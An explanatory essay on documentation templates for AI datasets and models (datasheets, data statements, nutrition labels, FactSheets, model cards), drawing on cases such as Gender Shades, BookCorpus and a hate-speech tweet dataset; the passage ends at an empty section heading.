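# Datasheets, dataset nutrition labels, model cards and other documentation templates for AI

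## Why datasets and models needed a standard description

Documentation templates for artificial intelligence are standard forms in which the makers of a dataset, model or AI service describe it for people who had no part in making it. A template has fixed headings or questions about matters such as where the data came from, who labelled it, what the model is for, and how often it makes mistakes and on which people. The best-known templates all date from 2018, when researchers at several universities and at Microsoft, IBM and Google proposed datasheets, data statements, the Dataset Nutrition Label, FactSheets and model cards. These researchers all worried that people were building products from datasets and models they knew very little about.

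### Datasets, labels, models and evaluations

A dataset is a collection of examples, such as photographs, recordings or film reviews. Many datasets also include labels, which are the answers a developer wants a program to give, such as "positive" or "negative" for a review, or "female" or "male" for a face. Labels usually come from annotators, who mark the examples one by one and may be trained experts or casual workers hired online. Some labels are already in the data, as when a researcher uses a film reviewer's star rating as a measure of the reviewer's opinion.

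A model is a program that a computer has adjusted during training until its outputs match the labels reasonably well. The developer evaluates it by running it on a test set, normally examples held back from training, and counting the wrong answers. The resulting accuracy figure depends on the test set as well as the model, so the same model can score very differently on another test set.

Most people who use datasets and models did not make them. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that anyone could download standard datasets and trained models, and that the large technology companies were building toolkits for customers with little or no expertise in machine learning. *Increasing Trust in AI Services through Supplier's Declarations of Conformity* (Hind, Mehta and colleagues, 2018) described speech translation services, where a supplier may chain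 together separate models for recognising, translating and synthesising speech while the customer sees only the audio going in and coming out. The customer may be several steps away from whoever chose the recordings or wrote the annotators' instructions, and what those people knew is lost unless somebody writes it down.

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) describes a 2017 experiment by Speer in which a program for detecting opinions rated reviews of Mexican restaurants as more negative than reviews of other restaurants with similar star ratings. The problem came from the program's word embeddings, which are numerical representations of words derived from a large body of text. In that text, "Mexican" often appeared near negative words. A developer working on restaurant reviews would have had little reason to examine that text.

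Researchers also often left out basic details about the data they had used. Bender and Friedman cited two surveys of conference papers on language technology, in which 33% to 81% of the papers did not name the language under study. The unnamed language always appeared to be English. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) reported an anonymous online survey in which 74% of respondents said their organisation had no explicit best practices for checking data before building a model.

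### Two cases: face analysis and hiring

The datasheets paper and the later model cards paper both cite a test of commercial face-analysis software. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, examined three services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that take a photograph of a face and return "male" or "female". Existing test sets contained too few dark-skinned women to be informative. In IJB-A, a benchmark that the US government released in 2015 with geographic diversity as an explicit aim, 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. So the two researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's place on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, a medical classification of skin type, and the researchers counted the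 first three types as lighter and the other three as darker. The error rates were:

| Service | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the overall figure, and a buyer would learn almost nothing from it about darker-skinned women. The average also depends on who is in the test set. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the parliamentary portraits. If the test set had IJB-A's mix of people instead, Microsoft's overall error rate would fall from 6.3% to about 2.2% with no change in the error rate for any of the four groups.

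Photographs from some of the African parliaments varied more in pose and lighting, which might have explained part of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru analyzed the South African portraits separately because these were consistent in quality and included many people from both skin groups. The services still misclassified between 23.8% and 36.0% of the darker-skinned women, and at most 1.6% of the lighter-skinned men.

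The vendors' documentation included none of this. No vendor reported results on an existing benchmark for gender classification or mentioned its training data. Microsoft's closest statement to a warning was that its algorithms "may not always be 100% precise", while Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy in its terms of use. The companies may well not have known the rates for each group themselves. A form with a space for results by skin type would not have produced those results, because somebody had to assemble the portraits first. But a buyer who saw the space left empty could have guessed that nobody had checked.

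The second case is Amazon's attempt to automate the screening of job applicants. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018, Reuters) reports that a team at the company had been working since 2014 on a tool that scored candidates from one to five stars. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function or location, using résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. They favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

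Amazon noticed the problem by 2015 and edited the programs to ignore those terms. The change did not guarantee that the programs would not sort people in other discriminatory ways, and the company disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Dastin relied on five anonymous sources. Amazon replied that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. The same sources said the tool also often recommended unqualified candidates, almost at random.

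The Amazon case is a weaker argument for documentation than it looks, because Amazon held the résumés, built the models and was the only customer, so no outsider was missing information about where the data came from. Gebru and colleagues still cite the story in the revised version of their paper, and it does partly support their argument. A team that has to write down, before training anything, that most of its examples come from men has an early chance to consider the consequences. Bender and Friedman used almost the same example, a résumé-review system that ranks women lower for programming jobs. Their example was probably hypothetical, since the journal dates their paper's revision to August 2018, two months before the Reuters report.

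They also had terms to distinguish the two cases. Pre-existing bias is unfairness in society that a system reproduces, as in the résumés. Emergent bias appears when people apply a system built for one context or population to another. The face-analysis results look like emergent bias, though this is partly a guess, because the vendors never disclosed whose faces they had trained on.

### Five proposals in a year

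Several groups had the idea of a standard form at nearly the same time. According to McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, data statements began in 2017 with a conversation between Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Batya Friedman of the university's Information School, who had just given a guest lecture in Bender's seminar. Bender and Friedman presented the work at New York University and Columbia that November, submitted their paper in May 2018 and published it that December.

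Gebru and six colleagues posted their draft on datasheets on 23 March 2018. A group centred on the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center followed in May with the Dataset Nutrition Label. In August a team at IBM proposed a supplier's declaration for AI services, which became known as a FactSheet. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) appeared in October.

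The groups knew of each other's work. Timnit Gebru co-wrote *Gender Shades*, *Datasheets for Datasets* and *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. Bender and Friedman discussed "converging proposals" in part of their paper, counted at least three other groups working in parallel, and judged datasheets the closest to their own scheme. Holland and colleagues discussed datasheets and the forthcoming data statements. Hind and colleagues said their declaration built on all three forms of dataset documentation, and Mitchell and colleagues cited all four earlier proposals and presented model cards as a complement to datasheets. Three groups seem to have come to dataset documentation more or less separately, and the two later proposals extended the idea to models and services.

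### What other fields already had

Biologists have had a reporting standard for gene-expression data since 2001, called MIAME ("minimum information about a microarray experiment"). A microarray is a device that measures the activity of many genes at once. Gebru and colleagues list MIAME among the existing practices that a datasheet might incorporate. In medicine, work began in 1993 on CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised trials, and 70 journals had endorsed it by the time Bender and Friedman wrote. One item on the checklist covers who was eligible to take part, because doctors need to judge whether the people in the trial resembled their own patient. TRIPOD, published in 2015, does a similar job for studies of models that predict a diagnosis or the course of a disease, and Mitchell and colleagues liken model cards to it.

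Language archives also had standards. The Open Language Archives Community, the Text Encoding Initiative and a European network called FLaReNet all prescribed descriptive information to publish with a collection of texts or recordings. Bender and Friedman explain that these standards were mainly meant to help people find a resource. A researcher could learn that a corpus existed and what language it was in, but could very rarely find a detailed account of whose speech it contained. Creators usually disclosed only whether the annotators were experts or crowdworkers.

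The scientific checklists MIAME, CONSORT and TRIPOD each serve one field, and their readers mostly want to judge a finished study. Nothing comparable existed for a collection of face photographs gathered from the web. A person who downloads one must decide instead whether to build something new from it, perhaps for a purpose its creators never considered.

Medicine also showed how slowly reporting habits change. A 1998 US regulation called for drug safety and efficacy data to be broken down by sex, race and age. Gebru and colleagues note that in 2013 most federally funded clinical trials still did not break down their results by sex.

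### Templates, schemas, logs, audits and certificates

A completed template is easy to confuse with other records that may accompany a dataset. Suppose a university releases a collection of face photographs and uses a documentation template. The dataset's creators answer open questions in their own words, including some that call for judgement, such as which uses to avoid.

A metadata schema is a list of fixed fields with defined formats or values, such as file type, licence, date and a standard language code. Software can search and compare thousands of these records, but they have little room for explanation. The World Wide Web Consortium recommended a schema for data tables in 2015, though Holland and colleagues found that data scientists had not widely adopted it. A provenance log records events, such as a file coming from a certain site on a certain day and a script then cropping it.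 Software can often keep the log automatically, but readers can't learn from it why anyone chose that site.

In an audit, somebody tests the product itself, as Buolamwini and Gebru did when they ran their portraits through the three face-analysis services. A certificate is a third party's statement that a product meets a defined standard. Hind and colleagues give the example of American consumer goods, where manufacturers may often declare that their own products comply with the safety rules, but an accepted laboratory has to test children's products.

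These categories overlap a little. Data statements include a standard language code, and the Dataset Nutrition Label has one module for metadata and another for provenance. But the 2018 proposals are all closer to a manufacturer's declaration than to a laboratory test, because the creator normally writes the document (Holland and colleagues leave open who makes a label) and nobody has to verify it.

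Hind and colleagues defended voluntary declarations, arguing that compulsory outside checks might stifle a young industry if imposed while the requirements were still immature. They also thought suppliers should not choose their own metrics and testing conditions, since they might choose flattering ones. To reconcile these positions, they proposed standardising the tests so precisely that a supplier's own results could be trusted. No such standards existed in 2018, so readers of any of these documents had to take the creator's word for much of the content.

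| Form | Object described | Authors | Model borrowed from elsewhere | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data statement | A language dataset | Bender and Friedman | Reporting of study populations in psychology and medicine | Developers, researchers and users of language technology |
| Datasheet | A dataset of any kind | Gebru and colleagues | Datasheets for electronic components | Dataset creators and the people who reuse their data |
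| Dataset Nutrition Label | A dataset, in the prototype a table | Holland and colleagues | "Nutrition Facts" labels on food | Data specialists choosing and checking training data |
| FactSheet | A complete AI service | Hind and colleagues | Supplier's declaration of conformity, as in telecommunications and transport | Customers of the service |
| Model card | A trained model | Mitchell and colleagues | Component datasheets, warning labels on food and toys, clinical results by group | Developers, adopting organisations, policymakers and people the model affects |

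## Datasheets for datasets

A datasheet is a document that answers a standard list of questions about how a dataset was made and how it should be used. Gebru and colleagues designed it to make dataset creators think about their assumptions and about what might go wrong after release. They also wanted to help users choose a dataset that suited their task and avoid misusing it by accident. A lesser aim was reproducibility, since a researcher who can't get hold of a dataset might be able to build a similar one from its datasheet.

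A datasheet's answers help users if they are correct, no matter who writes them and even if they are written years later. But the dataset's creators benefit only if they write the answers themselves, preferably while they can still change their plans.

### The questions

The version that Gebru and colleagues published in *Communications of the ACM* in December 2021 has 50 questions in seven groups, not counting "Any other comments?" at the end of each group. More than half are about what the dataset contains and how its creators collected it. In the questions, an "instance" is a single example, such as a photograph or a review.

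| Group | Number of questions | Examples, some shortened | Reason for asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 3 | For what purpose was the dataset created? Who funded it? | Creators have to put their reasons into words, and readers learn who had an interest in the result |
| Composition | 15 | How many instances are there? Are there any errors, sources of noise, or redundancies? | Users can judge whether the contents suit their task |
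| Collection process | 11 | Over what timeframe was the data collected? Did the individuals consent? | Creators notice problems early, and other researchers can build something similar |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | 3 | Was the "raw" data saved as well? | Users can tell whether the processing removed something they need |
| Uses | 5 | Has the dataset been used already? Are there tasks for which it should not be used? | Creators consider misuse, and users get a warning |
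| Distribution | 6 | Will the dataset have a copyright licence or terms of use? | Users know what they may do with it |
| Maintenance | 7 | Who will maintain the dataset? Is there an erratum? | Creators plan for corrections and tell users where to find them |

Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to read the composition and collection questions before they collect any data, and to answer them afterwards. A researcher who reads the question about consent before scraping photographs from the web can still look for another source. Creators should answer the distribution and maintenance questions before they release the data.

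Eight of the composition and collection questions apply only to data about people. Gebru and colleagues recommend interpreting this category broadly, to include any text a person wrote. A dataset of film reviews therefore counts, although a developer might think of it as data about films.

The preprocessing questions are few but matter a lot to users. Gebru and colleagues documented, as one example, a collection of film reviews that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee took from an internet newsgroup. Pang and Lee wanted clear cases, so on a five-star scale they labelled reviews with four or more stars positive and those with two or fewer negative, and discarded the rest. A model trained on this dataset therefore gets no lukewarm reviews. Nobody could easily guess this from the files, which contain only the two labels and the text with the ratings removed.

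### A trial on photographs of faces

Gebru and colleagues took roughly two years to settle the questions. They drew up a first list from their own experience and tested it by writing datasheets for two well-known datasets that they had not made: the film reviews and Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs that researchers at the University of Massachusetts released in 2007. They chose these two largely because the creators had documented them unusually well, which made the test fairly easy.

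According to the datasheet that Gebru and colleagues wrote, Labeled Faces in the Wild has 13,233 images of 5,749 people. Its creators made it for one task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person, and they wanted photographs from uncontrolled conditions, with varied poses and lighting. But they found the faces by running an automatic detector over news pictures, and it picked up few faces seen from the side, above or below. The dataset also has few pictures in very low light. A reader who compares the datasheet's answers about motivation and processing can work out that the images are somewhat less varied than "in the wild" suggests.

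The people in the photographs were 77.5% male and 83.5% White, and 1.57% were aged 20 or under. These figures come from a separate study in 2014, seven years after the release, rather than from the dataset's creators. Without that study, the datasheet would have had no numbers for age, sex or race. The datasheet lists who collected the data, what they were paid and when they collected it as "Unknown". According to the datasheet, nobody told the people in the photographs about the dataset or obtained their consent.

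A summary table in the datasheet also contains a small mistake. It lists 5,649 people, but the 1,680 people with several images and 4,069 with one add up to 5,749. The mistake does no harm here, but the form has no step for a second person to check the answers.

A more serious gap was that the early list included a question about what other tasks a dataset could serve but none about tasks to avoid. The datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild listed face identification (working out who somebody is) as one such other task. The missing warning is on the dataset's home page, *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, where the creators say they published the data to help researchers make progress, "not to provide a thorough vetting of commercial algorithms before deployment". That warning matters more than anything in the datasheet to a company about to trust a face-recognition product because of its high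 score on this dataset. Gebru and colleagues later added the "Uses" group of questions, which includes one about tasks for which nobody should use the data.

### What product teams and lawyers changed

After these trials, Gebru and colleagues gave the questions to product teams at two large American technology companies. They helped some of the teams write datasheets and noted where the questions did not get useful answers. Dozens of researchers, practitioners and policymakers commented on the public draft, and a team of lawyers reviewed the wording.

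Gebru and colleagues reworded the questions to discourage a plain yes or no. The early list included a question about whether the creators had kept the raw data. In the film-review datasheet, the whole answer was "Yes," which doesn't help anyone who wants the data. In the final list, that question also includes a request for a link to the raw data. Most of the 50 questions are still phrased as yes-or-no questions, so the detail has to come from the follow-up ("If so, please provide a description"). In the blank template that Microsoft hosts for them, the authors also warn creators not to treat the questions as a checklist, and invite them to add, revise or remove questions to fit their case.

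The early list ended with a separate section called "Legal & Ethical Considerations". Gebru and colleagues removed it because product teams were more likely to answer such questions when they were grouped with the relevant stage of the work. They moved questions about consent to the collection section and questions about offensive content to the composition section. They don't explain why this grouping helped, but teams may have assumed that a block of legal questions at the end of a form was another department's job.

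Feedback from lawyers led Gebru and colleagues to drop questions asking directly whether a dataset complied with regulations. Their datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild suggests why. They had answered that the dataset did not comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation because nobody had asked the subjects for consent. Consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data under that law, so its absence does not by itself show that the dataset failed to comply. Few companies would want an engineer to publish such a statement about their own product. The final questions are instead about facts, such as whether people knew about the collection and whether they could withdraw. Creators can answer these without legal training, but readers then have to work out the legal position themselves.

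In the early versions, Gebru and colleagues also saw a need for datasheets for trained models and for commercial programming interfaces, through which customers send data to a company's model and get back its results. They wrote no questions for either, leaving the organisations that make such products to develop a "datasheet for models" with their customers. Model cards began to serve this purpose later in 2018.

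### The comparison with electronic components

The name comes from electronics, and much of the case for datasheets rests on the comparison. Engineers build circuits from parts that other people made, and a small deviation in one part can ruin a circuit. Which deviations matter depends on the circuit. A capacitor's internal resistance, for example, is important in some power supplies and radio circuits but matters less in most others. So every component, from the cheapest resistor to the most complex processor, comes with a datasheet that engineers use to decide whether it is suitable. Gebru and colleagues argue that every dataset should have one too, because datasets are also parts of larger systems, where their flaws can spread and are hard to trace.

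The first part of the argument seems right, since developers build on data they didn't collect, and flaws in that data can surface far from their source. The weak step is the assumption that a developer can tell from reading a document whether a dataset is suitable.

Gebru and colleagues reproduce a capacitor datasheet in an appendix. The manufacturer states that the part works between −40°C and +85°C, that its capacitance is within 20% of the nominal value when measured at 120 hertz and 20°C, and that the capacitance will change by no more than 20% after 2,000 hours at working voltage and 85°C. Each entry has a quantity, test conditions and a limit, and a buyer with the right instrument can repeat the test. *Machine Learning Sensors* (2022) likewise describes sensor datasheets as a performance reference that buyers can check independently. Entries of this kind are regular enough for software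 to compare. *LLM-Driven, Datasheet-Aware Automated Hardware Compatibility Verification for Early-Stage, Pre-Schematic Embedded System Design* (2026) presents DEVICES, a program that checks whether the parts' documented requirements are compatible, using only the component datasheets and a plain-language description of the connections.

Most answers in a dataset's datasheet, unlike the values in a component's datasheet, are not standardized measurements. Creators must state whether their sample is representative of some larger set, for example, but representativeness has no unit, standard test or limit beyond which a dataset fails. A few entries do have numbers, such as the share of women in a set of photographs, but no standards body has settled how low that share can be. Gebru and colleagues recognized part of this difficulty, noting that component datasheets usually include a minimum set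 of tests and that two collections of faces meant for different settings would need different specifications.

In *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) object that datasheets rely on open-ended questions with no criteria for a good answer. They propose a scoring scheme called DataRubrics, which people or language models can apply. It covers ten dimensions of quality, including the data's source, its annotators and the checks on their work. This would make datasets easier to compare. But they also argue, correctly, that reviewers should judge a dataset by its purpose, because a small collection can be enough for one goal and a huge one too little for another. This limits the use of general scores, since a reviewer can score whether the creators checked their labels, but nobody can set an acceptable error rate for those labels without knowing what the model is for.

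The 20% tolerance applies to each capacitor in the series, whereas figures about a dataset usually describe the whole collection. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) gives the example of XtremeSpeech, which covers four countries and four languages and has exemplary documentation at the level of the collection. The kappa score for the Kenyan part, however, was 0.13. Kappa measures how far annotators agree beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none beyond chance. A developer who read the documentation and then trained a model for Kenya would be relying on labels with little agreement beyond chance.

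Documentation in electronics is also less tidy than the comparison implies. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an attempt to compile checkable claims from three sensor datasheets. One, for a light sensor, gave no figure for linearity, so the compiler had to drop a claim. Elsewhere, the compiler had wrongly treated a typical value as a maximum. The capacitor's manufacturer disclaims any warranty. Still, an engineer who finds a figure missing at least knows which figure to look for.

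Gebru and colleagues observe that a hardware builder would never buy a component without a datasheet, because they couldn't know how it would behave. This gives manufacturers a strong reason to write datasheets. Users of free datasets have rarely rejected one for lacking documentation, and Gebru and colleagues hoped that introducing datasheets would itself encourage more careful habits. Some organisations could make datasheets a requirement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that no training dataset enter an organisation's registry without one.

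### BookCorpus and documentation debt

BookCorpus was widely used despite having almost no documentation. Researchers at the University of Toronto and MIT compiled it around 2014 by downloading free novels from Smashwords, a site for self-published ebooks. They wanted to match passages in books with scenes in films. Other researchers then used it to train more than thirty language models, including Google's BERT and some of OpenAI's GPT models. The original paper described the data in a short paragraph and six summary statistics, such as the number of books and the average length of a sentence.

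Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, wrote the missing datasheet for BookCorpus. They take the term "documentation debt" from Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors, who used it to describe popular language models' dependence on poorly documented datasets. BookCorpus's creators had by then withdrawn it. Bandy and Vincent got the files through a security hole in the creators' website, which they reported, so an ordinary user could not have checked the findings below.

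The paper that introduced BookCorpus gave its size as 11,038 books. Bandy and Vincent found 11,038 files but only 7,185 different books, so over a third of the files were surplus copies. Of the 7,185 books, 2,930 appeared more than once, and six appeared five times. Many of the duplicates seem to have arisen because Smashwords lists a book under several genres. Bandy and Vincent also found 98 empty files, and 655 files with fewer than the 20,000 words that the creators had set as a minimum. Romance made up 26.1% of the collection, compared with 16.0% of the books publicly listed on Smashwords in 2021, and some of the romances were sexually explicit. Duplicates may not have mattered much for matching books to films, but they matter more for a language model, and later creators of training data worked to remove repeated text.

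The licence problems were worse. BookCorpus had no stated licence, but many of its books did. Bandy and Vincent found 111 copies of a notice forbidding redistribution "for commercial or non-commercial purposes", and 109 copies of a similar notice stating that a free book was still under copyright. They concluded that distributing BookCorpus had violated the restrictions on many of its books, but left the detailed legal questions to copyright experts. Of the 2,680 books they matched to current listings, 406 were no longer free.

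A datasheet written this late can describe the files but not the decisions behind them. In their datasheet for BookCorpus, Bandy and Vincent entered "Unknown" for who collected the data, when they collected it, and whether anyone kept the raw data. On which tasks to avoid, they advised caution with any task and left a fuller answer to later work.

Their datasheet has errors of its own. It gives the number of books that now cost money as 438 in one answer and 406 in two other passages. It also estimates that about 3,490 authors contributed to the dataset, but the calculation swaps two digits, using 7,815 books instead of 7,185. The correct result is about 3,210. These errors do not affect the main findings, but a datasheet is meant to record such facts accurately.

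### The case against automation

Gebru and colleagues do not intend the writing of datasheets to be automated because automation, though convenient, would let creators skip the thinking involved. But in early versions of the paper they planned an interactive tool that would turn a creator's answers into a finished datasheet, so their objection does not cover software that handles the form while a person supplies the content.

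BookCorpus suggests that even this line is too strict. Its creators could hardly have noticed thousands of duplicate files by reflecting, but a simple program that compares files would have found them. Running such a program before release would give creators the duplicates to think about. But no program can determine from the files why the creators chose free novels, or whether they considered what the novelists might want.

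Software that reads the accompanying paper instead of the data has the same limit. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can fill in a standard dataset record from research papers. In the 102 papers whose records human annotators had checked, 35.6% of the entries on topics such as collection, annotation and limitations had no answer in the paper, compared with 11.9% of basic entries such as the name and licence. A model should leave such entries blank, and the dataset's creators would have to fill them in.

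But Arda and colleagues report that people added more than 32,000 datasets a month in 2025 to Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models. Nobody is going to write 50 careful answers for each of those, so software should probably measure whatever it can and leave creators to explain their choices. Supporters of the original argument could reply that creators will approve a half-finished document without thinking about it. That may be true, but Gebru and colleagues present careful reflection as an aim of the form and don't measure whether people who fill it in by hand make better decisions.

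### Data that keeps changing, and people nobody can ask

The datasheet format is designed for a dataset that is finished before release. Gebru and colleagues concede that frequently changing data is a problem. If a dataset changes infrequently, they recommend a new datasheet with each version.

There is no longer a single version of BookCorpus, because its creators withdrew it and their website now tells visitors to collect their own version from Smashwords. Shawn Presser did roughly that in 2020, and the resulting dataset is called BookCorpusOpen. The copy that Bandy and Vincent examined had 17,868 texts. Romance's share had fallen from 26.1% to 18.0%, and the "Vampires" category, which had 600 books in the original, was gone. A datasheet for the original would therefore mislead users of BookCorpusOpen, even though both collections come from the same website by much the same method.

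A continuous stream of data is even harder to document. Suppose a company retrains a model every night on whatever people typed into its search engine that day. The datasheet's answers about purpose, funding and method of collection could stay accurate for years, but the number of instances, the share in each language and the known errors would be out of date by the next morning. The company could replace those answers with dated figures that a program recalculates daily, but software would then produce much of the datasheet.

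Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that creators rarely build datasets from the ground up. Creators often scrape data from an existing source, with no way to obtain consent or learn who the people in it are. In these cases, Gebru and colleagues suggest using whatever context is available. Their example is a collection of emails from employees of the energy company Enron. Demographic details aren't available for each writer, but some are available for the company as a whole. These are a weak substitute, since the employees whose emails were collected may not resemble the rest of the workforce.

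The form does make a lack of consent public. For both Labeled Faces in the Wild and BookCorpus, the answer to the consent question is no. The use of their books seems to have surprised the novelists, one of whom told *The Guardian*, as quoted by Bandy and Vincent, that "it didn't even occur to me that a machine could read my book". But a creator can truthfully record the lack of consent and still release the data, without having to tell the novelists or remove their books. The early datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild also shows how easily an author can explain the problem away. Gebru and colleagues recorded that nobody had informed the people in the photographs, but judged the risk of harm to be minimal because the pictures were already public, though some of those people might have disagreed.

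Privacy also limits what creators can find out about a dataset. To check whether it is unfair to some group, they often need to know who belongs to that group, but Gebru and colleagues note that they may lack these labels for legal or privacy reasons. A creator who wants to describe the people in scraped data more fully may have to guess their race or age from photographs, and so record information those people never chose to disclose.

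## Data statements for language data

A data statement describes a language dataset, focusing on the people whose language it contains and the people who labelled it. Bender and Friedman intend it to help developers and users judge how far experimental results might generalise, where software built on the data would be suitable, and what biases that software might have. The headings of a data statement can be more specific than the questions in a datasheet, which has to suit any kind of data. They cover such things as dialect and whether speech was scripted.

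Data statements are partly based on how psychologists and medical researchers describe the people they study, as in CONSORT's item on who was eligible for a trial. Language technology needs similar information because a program trained on one group's speech may work badly for another.

Friedman contributed value sensitive design, an approach to designing technology that accounts for human values. Its practitioners consider everyone a system affects, including people who never use it, such as someone whose web page a search engine hides. McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024) explain in *Data Statements* that the approach combines conceptual, technical and empirical work in repeated rounds. For data statements, Bender and Friedman first defined the biases they hoped to reduce, then tried the form on two datasets, and later held a workshop for dataset creators.

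### Three kinds of bias

Bender and Friedman use the definition of bias that Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published in 1996. A computer system is biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. An occasional random error is therefore not a bias, and neither is a consistent but fair difference in treatment.

The restaurant reviews showed pre-existing bias, which a system picks up from society. Speech recognition shows emergent bias, since it works better for speakers who resemble the people in its training data. Technical bias comes from design choices that look neutral, such as the order in which a program processes its data. A hiring program that lists equally good applicants alphabetically would have this bias if employers read only the first page.

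A description of the speakers is most useful against emergent bias. A hospital that wants to transcribe elderly patients can check whether the training data included anyone over 70. To spot pre-existing bias, the reader also has to know which prejudices a given kind of text is likely to contain. Bender and Friedman say that knowing the word embeddings came from general web text was key to explaining the restaurant scores, but that explanation came after the system had gone wrong. Most technical bias would not show up in a data statement. A note on recording quality might reveal a poor microphone, but no description of the applicants would reveal the alphabetical list.

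### The 2018 schema

The first version of the data statement has nine headings, in which "speaker" includes writers. The right-hand column below gives shortened answers for one of Bender and Friedman's two test cases, a set of about 19,000 tweets labelled for hate speech.

| Heading | What the creator describes | Answer for the tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Curation rationale | Which texts the dataset includes, and why | Results of searches for contentious terms, plus the timelines of some prolific users |
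| Language variety | A standard language tag and a description in prose | English, including at least Australian and American; other varieties unknown |
| Speaker demographic | Age, gender, ethnicity, native language, social class, number of speakers, any disordered speech | More than 1,500 accounts, probably mostly white adults; gender and class unknown |
| Annotator demographic | Similar personal details, and relevant training | Detailed figures for 16 experts; only countries of residence for 1,065 crowdworkers |
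| Speech situation | Time, place, medium, spontaneity, intended audience | Informal public tweets from April 2013 to December 2015 |
| Text characteristics | Genre and topic | Racist tweets mainly about Islam; many sexist tweets about a television show |
| Recording quality | Equipment and conditions, for audio or video | Not applicable |
| Other | Anything else relevant, such as who the curators were | Not applicable |
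| Provenance appendix | Data statements for any source datasets | Not applicable |

The language tag follows an internet standard called BCP 47. The three parts of "yue-Hant-HK" stand for Cantonese, traditional Chinese characters and Hong Kong. The prose adds details that a tag can't express, such as whether the writers also speak Mandarin. Many conference papers did not name the language they studied, so even the tag alone would have improved them.

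A data statement includes speaker details because pronunciation, word choice and grammar vary with age, class and the other listed characteristics. Annotators have their own heading because their experience of language affects how they understand what they label. If a system later fails, a developer can consider separately whether the fault came from the texts or from the labels.

The full answers make up the long form, which belongs in the paper that introduces a dataset and in the documentation of any system built with it. Every later paper that uses the dataset should include a short form of 60 to 100 words and a pointer to the long form. Bender and Friedman want this even for famous datasets, so that researchers consider each time whether the data suits the new purpose. They estimate that writing a statement takes two to three hours once the information is available. Collecting the information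 can take much longer, and a project may need approval from an ethics board to ask people for personal details.

### Nineteen thousand tweets

Waseem and Hovy collected most of the tweets for *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People* (2016), because they wanted to train a program to detect racism and sexism. A random sample would have contained very little of either, so they searched for 17 terms. These included slurs as well as words such as "immigrant" and "MKR", short for the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*, whose female contestants attracted sexist comments. According to the data statement, the first suggestions came from feminist Facebook groups, and the researchers added more from the tweets they found and from intuition. They labelled 16,914 tweets, of which 3,383 were sexist, 1,972 racist and the rest neither.

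In a second paper, Waseem compared crowdworkers' labels with those of experts recruited for their understanding of intersectional feminism, which considers how sexism combines with racism and other disadvantages. The experts were 13 women and three men aged 20 to 40, nearly all native speakers of Danish.

A careful reader can infer from this that a filter built with the tweets will have been trained on many examples of hostility towards Muslims and towards contestants on one television show, but far fewer of other kinds of hate speech. The experts may have missed some Australian slang, and their view of sexism may differ from that of a company's moderators. Waseem and Hovy's check of their labels supports the concern about annotators. Their outside reviewer, a 25-year-old student of gender studies, mostly agreed with them, with a kappa of 0.84, but 85% of the disagreements were about sexism,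 and 98% of her changes were to "neither".

The data statement was less helpful about who wrote the tweets. It gives a figure of more than 1,500 accounts, which does not show how few people wrote most of the abusive ones. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that a single account had written 99% of the racist tweets and two accounts over 70% of the sexist ones. A program could therefore score well by learning one person's writing style. Waseem and Hovy had already reported in 2016 that all the racist tweets came from nine users, but the data statement left out this warning. The schema includes the number of speakers but not how much each contributed.

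Wiegand and colleagues also found that words such as "football" and "commentator" appeared almost exclusively in abusive tweets, because many of the sexist tweets were about women in sport. They trained a classifier on the dataset and ran it on 500 random tweets containing "football" or "sport". It marked 70% as abusive, though at most about 5% were. The data statement mentions the cooking show but not football. Its writers may not have noticed the problem, but a short program that lists the words most closely associated with each label would have shown it. Still, Wiegand and colleagues say they could investigate this dataset only because its creators had documented so meticulously how they made it.

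The annotator section also leaves out Waseem and Hovy, who labelled the original 16,914 tweets, and gives a social class for only 14 of the 16 experts.

Bender and Friedman's own short form for this dataset is about 70 words long. It covers the annotators' training and the deliberately high share of hate speech, but leaves out the television show, the focus on Islam and the lack of information about the writers. An alternative that also uses the later findings might read:

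> About 19,000 English tweets from 2013–2015, labelled for racism and sexism. The curators searched for contentious terms, so hate speech is much more common than on Twitter overall. About 23% of the tweets concern an Australian cooking show, and most racist tweets concern Islam. Three accounts wrote most of the hateful tweets. The writers' gender and class are unknown. The annotators were the curators, 16 experts with a background in feminist activism, mostly native speakers of Danish, and 1,065 crowdworkers. [Link to the long form]

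### Imagining widespread use

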